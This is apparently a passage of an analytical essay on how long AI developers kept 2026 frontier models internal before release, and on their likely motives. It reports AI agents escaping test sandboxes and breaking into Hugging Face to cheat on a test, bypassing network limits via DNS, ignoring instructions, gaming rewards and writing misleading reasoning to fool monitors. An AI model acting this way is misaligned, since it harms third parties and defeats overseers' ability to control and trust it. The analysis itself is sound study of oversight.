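Mythos Preview has the best-documented start of internal use, but its lag has no clear end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and only selected partners got access. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so the 15 weeks measure how long the public waited for a substitute for Mythos Preview. Customers lost Fable 5 after three days because of the government's export restriction, and Anthropic began restoring it on 1 July, 18 weeks after its staff started using Mythos Preview. The wait was longer still for cybersecurity work, because Fable 5 passes those requests to an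 older model.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 20 days before it began releasing the model. By 14 August, OpenAI was already slowing the release because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The phased rollout reported in Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) began 20 days later. The true lag is longer, because OpenAI must have had a working version for some time before it could judge the model's hacking abilities.

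OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1. Customers waited that long for a replacement, but the gap measures how long OpenAI kept a model to itself only if its staff kept using GPT-6.1 in the meantime.

### Is the lag getting longer?

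The table doesn't show a trend. The lag from announcement to general release fell from nine months for GPT-2 to four for o3 and two for Mythos Preview, if Fable 5 counts as its release. But developers choose when to announce a model, so a shorter lag may only mean that they waited longer to announce it. Only two figures for the lag from internal use are reasonably firm, six months for GPT-4 and 15 weeks for Mythos Preview. The three-week figures for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are minimums, so the true lag for either could be six months.

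Averaging the lags of released models would also miss the most important change, which is developers withholding models for longer. If a developer releases nine models after two months each and never releases a tenth model, the average is still two months. If developers are starting to withhold models for longer, the evidence will appear first among models that have no release date, such as Model 2 and OpenAI's mathematics model.

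Even those cases may not be new. If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic was already using an unreleased model to produce training data in 2024. Outsiders learned about that model from a chip analyst, whereas Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2. An increase in known cases could therefore mean that developers are disclosing more, as well as withholding more.

### Anthropic's Model 2

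Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model, on 14 August 2026 in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The report covers the period up to 15 July. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps on its own) and generating data. The report also mentions Model 1, another unreleased model, which was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't expect to use Model 1 widely, inside or outside the company.

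Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these. But staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, so it is a working tool even if it is also an experiment. That makes it a clear case of withholding, whatever the motive. Model 1 is a doubtful case because Anthropic made little use of it.

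The report called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller one than the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also described Model 2 as more capable than Mythos 5.

Press accounts put Model 2 at 162.79 and Mythos 5 at 161.29 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that 1.5-point lead with about a month of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the estimates have wide error bars, so the two models might be equally capable.

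The other score comes from CoBench, which tests how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. If the score is the share of tasks that a model completes, Model 2 failed a quarter fewer tasks than Mythos 5. That is a substantial gain in the kind of work that gives a developer a reason to keep a model to itself. However, Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than the preview that came before it, which suggests that a difference of a few points may not mean much. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 points and Mythos Preview by 8.

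Mowshowitz thinks the index understates Model 2's capabilities, perhaps because Anthropic didn't give it the general skills that a product needs. He infers from the comparison with Mythos Preview that Model 2 may be several releases ahead for internal purposes. That inference is weak, because Anthropic said only that the improvement fell short of an exceptionally large jump, which could also describe a modest improvement. But his explanation for the low index score is plausible, since a model built for research could be much better at research while scoring only slightly higher on an average of many tests.

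Anthropic didn't run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, according to The Next Web. A company with no plan to sell a model has less need to know how it responds to the public. Without the full set, outsiders lack most of the scores they would use to compare Model 2 with the models on sale. Anthropic was also less sure of its own assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

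### Did customers ever get Model 2?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, nine days after the end of the period covered by the Risk Report. Opus 5 was not a substitute for Model 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale. Opus 5 was still unreleased in mid-July, so an unreleased model is not necessarily more capable than those already on sale.

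Fable 5.1 is a better candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of "our latest and most capable large language model". If that phrase covers internal models, customers could buy something at least as good as Model 2 by 1 September, seven weeks after the end of the period covered by the Risk Report, though only with the public version's safeguards. But companies often use such phrases to describe only their products, so Model 2 may have stayed ahead. It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 is a finished form of Model 2, a successor trained partly on its output or an unrelated model.

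The same uncertainty applies to the models Anthropic released later in the autumn. A developer can truthfully say it never released a certain model even if it sells a close descendant under another name. Customers stop waiting once the descendant is on sale, but the date Anthropic first used Model 2 matters more to a rival that wants to know how long Anthropic had a better research tool. The Risk Report's coverage date is only the latest possible date for that first use.

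### A small gap in 2025, a large one in 2026?

A common view in 2025 was that internal models were rarely much better than public ones. Competition supported this view, because the top US companies were so closely matched that any company that withheld a much better model risked losing customers.

There was also evidence against that view, such as OpenAI's unreleased olympiad model and Kokotajlo's guess that new capabilities typically existed for months before developers announced them. The gap between internal and released models was probably small in everyday work and larger in a few fields where developers were trying new methods.

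Accounts from November 2026 describe a much larger gap. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees said that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) also reports that both companies have much more capable models than those they offer. Both articles summarise the Axios report by Mills, so they are not independent confirmations.

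IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that the commentator Andrew Curran thought attitudes among people he knew at the developers had begun to change in June, as models became more persistent and did better in internal tests. This is one person's impression, but June came before the Risk Report's account of Model 2, which had a lead of 1.5 index points. The people Curran knew either were reacting to something the index doesn't capture or had seen early results from later models.

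The mathematical results are stronger evidence that internal systems could do things no one had done with a public model, but they don't show how much was due to the model rather than to the compute or the mathematicians.

OpenAI's perplexity scores, which cover 13 models, are the only published series that places an internal model on the same scale as its predecessors. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, a three-month lag represents as much progress as 21 months did before.

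A steady fall in perplexity can also produce sudden gains in ability. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expects new capabilities when its models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. At the 2026 pace, a developer would need less than five months to get from 0.76, where its models began solving long-open mathematics problems, to 0.70. Staff could therefore have a model with abilities that the public version lacks, even if their scores differed only slightly.

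The two views could both be right if the gap widened during 2026. The Model 2 figures are for July, the employees were speaking in November, and OpenAI's scores suggest that progress was fast enough for the gap to widen in that time. But the measurements show a much smaller gap than the employees describe, and nobody outside the companies has run the November models and their public counterparts on the same broad set of tests.

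### What developers choose to disclose

A developer decides which internal models the public hears about, and usually when. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) said that the company publishes system cards only when it releases a model, and risk reports every three to six months. A model that staff began using on 16 July 2026 would have missed the August report by a day. If Anthropic said nothing about it earlier, it would first appear in a report between mid-November and mid-February, four to seven months after staff started using it. A developer could release a model and replace it within that time.

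OpenAI has begun to say more about internal use in its release documents. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the internal deployment of both GPT-6.2 models. But OpenAI published the card on the day it released the models, when exclusive internal use had ended.

Developers don't always answer outsiders' questions about their internal models. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't addressed this question or fully answered most of the others. His questions were about security incidents, not capabilities, but a developer that won't give Congress a count of incidents is unlikely to volunteer a full comparison of its models.

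Developers themselves also have trouble measuring the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. To judge whether the model could easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, so one person changing their mind would have shifted the result by 6 percentage points. A survey like this can show that a new model is useful, but it can't reliably show whether the model is one month or six months ahead of its predecessor.

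Perplexity avoids that problem, since a model can always predict text a little better. But Hindustan Times points out that no comparable figures are available from other developers. METR's chart also plots models by release date, so if OpenAI delays a release by three months, that model's point moves three months to the right and progress looks slower than it was inside the company.

### What an internal model is like to use

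Even a complete set of test scores wouldn't show how much an internal model helps its developer. An unfinished model may not yet have been trained to follow instructions or engineered to run cheaply. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", in the company's words. Staff have to spend time checking the work of a research assistant that oversteps its instructions.

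The best results can also depend on exceptional spending on compute, as with the o3 preview and OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. No developer could give every employee that much compute for every task.

Suppose an internal model completes a task 60 percent of the time and the public model 50 percent, but one attempt with the internal model costs as much as ten with the public one. If the attempts are independent and staff can easily recognise a correct answer, ten attempts with the public model will give them one 99.9 percent of the time. The public model is then the better tool for that task, although it scores lower. The internal model is worth its cost when answers are hard to check or when the public model fails at every attempt for the same reason. Answers are hard to check in much of AI research, where a researcher may need weeks of experiments to learn whether an idea was good.

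### Models that are partly released

Restricted releases make it hard to classify a model as internal or public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* The lag continued for the general public, who still had no access, but it had at least partly ended for the partners that compete with Anthropic.

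How far Fable 5's users were behind Anthropic's staff depended on the task. Anthropic reports scores for Fable 5 close to those of Mythos 5, except where the safety classifiers intervene, so on most work the public was behind only by the difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2. The gap was wider in biology and cybersecurity. It was also wider in frontier AI research, because of the limits on Fable 5, so the 12.5-point difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5 on CoBench probably understates how far behind outside AI researchers were.

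Restricted release lets some outsiders test the claims, but those who assessed Mythos Preview reached conflicting conclusions even about cybersecurity alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?* argues that Mythos Preview tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every test by Britain's AI Security Institute, including the broad ones, and scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted on a Microsoft test.

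Both could be right, because they compare Mythos Preview with different things. A model can arrive seven months earlier than past progress would suggest and still have an equal on the market, if another developer has also moved faster than the trend. Anthropic's internal model would then be far ahead of Anthropic's own products but level with OpenAI's, so customers willing to switch could get an equally capable model.

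## Why were models held back in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a new flagship model from the public for a time. AI was already doing much of the coding at these companies, so we would expect delays like these if the argument from research advantage is right. But none of the companies said it was protecting a research advantage. They said that hackers might misuse the models or, in one case, that the model didn't reliably follow its instructions.

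A company has little reason to admit that it is protecting a research lead. But it can less easily hide who gets access to a model, which uses it blocks, and when it puts the model on sale, and these choices give some evidence about its motives.

### How to tell the motives apart

| Main motive | What outsiders get | What the developer's staff do | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research advantage | Nothing or a weaker model, with rivals last in line | Use the model as much as they can | Rivals catch up, or the developer has something better |
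| Fear of misuse | Access for trusted organisations, or a version that refuses dangerous requests | Keep using the model | Better safeguards |
| Fear of losing control of the model | Nothing | Use it less, or stop | Better behaviour or monitoring |
| Shortage of compute | A small or expensive supply | Compete with customers for chips | More chips or cheaper inference |
| Government pressure | Whatever officials allow | Usually keep using the model | Official consent |

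Fear of losing control is the easiest motive to recognise, because a developer acting on that fear stops using its own model and gives up the research the model would have done.

Fear of misuse and desire for a research advantage are much harder to tell apart as motives. A developer that fears misuse by criminals will withhold the model from the public but let its own staff use it, since it has vetted them and can monitor what they do. A developer that wants a research lead will do the same. If an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that either would produce this pattern 90 percent of the time, the observer should still think them equally likely after seeing it.

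The details of how a developer limits access can be more informative about its motive. Suppose it also gives the model to a direct competitor. If a developer worried about misuse would do this 40 percent of the time, and one protecting a research lead only 5 percent of the time, even odds between the two motives would become eight to one in favour of worry about misuse. It also helps to know whether the developer blocks use of the model for hacking or for AI research, and whether it improved its safeguards before the release.

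| Model | Stated reason | Who had access at first | Internal use | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit software flaws | About 50 partners | Continued | Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June instead |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Its hacking abilities might be critical | OpenAI's staff, then selected organisations | Partly paused | On sale from September, without advanced hacking help |
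| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | No known outsiders | Probably interrupted, then unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November instead |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Hackers might misuse it | Governments and vetted partners | Continued | On sale from 13 October |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown AI could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

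Anthropic's partners included Google and Microsoft, which build competing models. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect its research lead, it would have left them out. Including them made sense as a defense against hackers, because so many people depend on their software. But access for security work may not have extended to their AI researchers, so Anthropic may have helped its competitors less than their inclusion suggests.

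Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview throughout, and the company reported that the model made them four times as productive. Anthropic therefore gained a research advantage, whether or not it meant to.

The later release of Fable 5 also fits both explanations. By June, Anthropic had classifiers that sent requests about hacking and biology to an older model, and a company worried about misuse would wait for that kind of improvement. But by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as good at hacking in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so Anthropic also had less of a lead to protect. The limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI research are the clearest sign of a research motive, though Anthropic justified those as a safety measure too.

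Limited compute may have contributed. Anthropic was short of chips that spring and rationed Fable 5 to subscribers at launch. But it could have rationed Mythos Preview in the same way, or charged more for it, instead of holding it back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models escaped their test environment through a zero-day flaw, one unknown to the software's makers. The models then broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on the test, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

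Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

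Keeping the stronger model off the market did nothing to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI had a milder warning from another internal model, trained for long tasks. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) reports that this model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions were to use the company's internal chat.

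### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

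OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full hacking abilities.

These measures suggest two worries. The pauses restricted OpenAI's own work soon after its agents had attacked another company, which fits a fear of losing control. The limits on the released model fit a fear of misuse, because they restrict hacking but leave customers free to use Astra for most other work. Rivals can even rent Astra to write training code, which OpenAI would have blocked first if it had mainly wanted to protect its research.

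However, Astra may not have been OpenAI's best research tool by September. The company also had the unreleased model that produced its mathematics results, and it was already preparing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could therefore have released Astra while still wanting a lead in research.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's next pause is the best evidence that research advantage was not its main motive. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes the incident that led to it. On 20 September, an agent in training that had been assigned to look up information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then got around the network restrictions through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

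OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run. It also paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the API kept running. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Without tools, a model can suggest ideas but can't run code or start experiments. OpenAI therefore gave up much of the research value of its best models for 11 days, while customers kept using the released ones. A company seeking a research advantage would have done nearly the opposite. Fear of misuse by outsiders doesn't explain the pause either, and a company short of chips would hardly have stopped its own most valuable work.

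News reports differ about what caused the pause. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites, not to the chatbot query. In both accounts, agents did things OpenAI hadn't authorised, so the conclusion about motive is the same either way.

OpenAI may also have had self-interested reasons. An agent that contacts an outside chatbot could give away research secrets, and a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have brought much tighter regulation. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing. At the recent pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index, even a complete 11-day halt would have set OpenAI back less than half a point, and it could still use older models during the pause. The company has since pointed out that it paused without knowing whether other developers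 applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In a document published on 18 November, OpenAI said it had held the model back to have more time to meet its safety criteria, Exame reports.

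The stated problem was control, since the model overstepped its authority in internal tests. The September pause probably covered GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was one of OpenAI's most capable models, but whether staff resumed using it in October is unclear. If they used it heavily, OpenAI got the research benefit of a model it considered unfit for customers. If they didn't, the company treated the danger as equally serious inside and outside the company, and the case wouldn't count as withholding.

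The reason may also have been commercial. A customer who asks an agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to rewrite the whole disk. A company might shelve a model that does this as it would any faulty product, even if it didn't believe the model was dangerous.

OpenAI's later releases don't suggest that it was keeping research ability to itself. It soon sold GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra in coding, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The replacement took seven weeks, about as long as one would expect if the company needed time to fix the model's behaviour.

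### Gemini 4 Argon

Google withheld its model for the shortest time. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and said it would be "rolling out soon". Arab News reported his explanation that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach". Governments and trusted partners could use Argon through Google's Fairwind Program, which is for organisations that need its most advanced cybersecurity models. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

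Google's staff used the model too. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that, according to Google, Argon helped increase code submissions by the company's AI agents by more than 35 percent and reduce the number of changes staff had to undo by nearly a third. Chrome engineers used it to reorganise hundreds of files in a codebase of about 40 million lines. Google would again be expected to combine internal use with restricted outside access whether it was worried about misuse or wanted a research advantage.

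But Google had little to gain by denying Argon to its rivals. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* notes that the model only matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, and OpenAI was already selling Astra. Thirteen days is also a very short research lead, equal to about half a point on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace of progress.

A shortage of compute is also an unlikely explanation. Google could hardly have added much capacity in two weeks, and it launched Argon at half price until the end of November, which encourages customers to use it more. It did leave out free Gemini users, perhaps to save chips.

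That leaves misuse, which was Google's stated reason, and possibly a wish to please the US government. It isn't obvious what became safer in those two weeks. Google released Argon even though its safety assessment couldn't rule out that the model had reached several of the company's danger thresholds, as Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It did so despite also finding that Argon could often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a reason to, though this made the model worse at hard tasks.

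Google also held back less than any other developer that autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. If those signs had made Google want to keep its best models for research, its releases should have slowed.

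### Anthropic's pause in training

Anthropic's Claude models had also reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. During the summer, the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three such incidents. An outside partner had set up the test networks incorrectly. The models scanned public addresses and, in one case, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports.

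Anthropic responded by pausing non-essential training, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Like OpenAI's pauses, this slowed the company's own development and gave it no advantage over rivals. But staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily in mid-July, and there is no sign that Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic apparently thought the danger came from particular training and test environments, and that it could control the models well enough elsewhere.

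### The Axios report

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that researchers had found no technical solution.

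The sources described two problems. First, as models trained with reinforcement learning become more capable, they get better at earning rewards in ways their developers didn't intend, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

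People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new models at all. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

One proposal was to keep the models inside the companies and sell products for business, science and mathematics that draw on the models' abilities. Kantrowitz recommended something similar in July, on commercial grounds. The most worried researchers objected that even testing and using such models internally was very risky, according to Freedom Bunker.

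OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

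Anthropic's answer is hard to reconcile with a policy of internal use only, at least if the fear is loss of control. That policy makes more sense as protection against misuse or as a way to keep a research lead. In Mills's account, nobody gave a research lead as the reason, but the policy would produce one anyway.

### How far to trust the sources

Mills didn't name her sources, so readers can't tell how many work at each company, or how many have used the models rather than heard about them from colleagues. Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news report but a very small share of the two companies' staff. Alarmed people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic in August, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK. Named testimony would be easier to check.

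The companies' published reports support part of the account, confirming that internal models sometimes overstep their limits but not that they are impossible to control. OpenAI has described internal models that ignored instructions and escaped from tests. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real web forms and got around limits on their access to data and tools. It said the incidents had little impact and didn't involve customer data.

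Sceptics also doubt the warnings because they suspect the motives behind them. David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic, has accused its allies of wanting the government to control "all the models and all the chips". Others say that frightening stories help the leading developers get rules that keep competitors out. That motive could also explain a pause, because a company that wants rules to restrict its rivals is more convincing if it has already slowed down. It explains what the employees said less well, since many of them were criticising their own executives.

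Exame points out that neither company had decided to keep all its future models internal. OpenAI had released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the report appeared.

### New restrictions at Anthropic

On 30 November, six days after the report, Anthropic announced restrictions that give more direct evidence of its motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow AI development and described steps the company had taken on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company did this to meet a higher standard of safety, not because of a specific incident (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

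Delaying pretraining postpones the next research tool as well as the next product, so a company intent on a research lead should avoid it. Six weeks is about two-thirds of two months, the longest lead that Lifland and Kokotajlo thought any top US company had at the end of 2025. The delay would matter even more if Anthropic's pace of development has about doubled in a year, as METR estimated from the company's internal data and staff interviews. METR attributed much of the increase to AI.

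Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some of the company's other work would also help protect a research lead. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But it has also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

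Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay describes two further measures. One is a hold on Anthropic's new frontier releases until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Taken alone, the hold could reflect either concern about misuse or a wish to keep a research advantage, because outsiders have to wait while staff can keep using the new models.

The other measure bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. This restricts the use that a developer seeking a research advantage would value most, and preventing misuse by outsiders would not require it. Amodei argues that people need time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

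A 14-day delay may slow Anthropic's research very little. Suppose the new model lets researchers work at twice their unaided pace and the previous one at 1.8 times. Using the old model for 14 more days would lose 0.2 × 14, or about three days of unaided research. A 90-day wait would lose 18 days. The longer wait would be a much better test of whether Anthropic puts control ahead of speed, but Anthropic wants the law to require the same wait of its rivals.

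Outsiders would need access to the company's internal work to know whether it follows the rule. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have much the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that developers haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.
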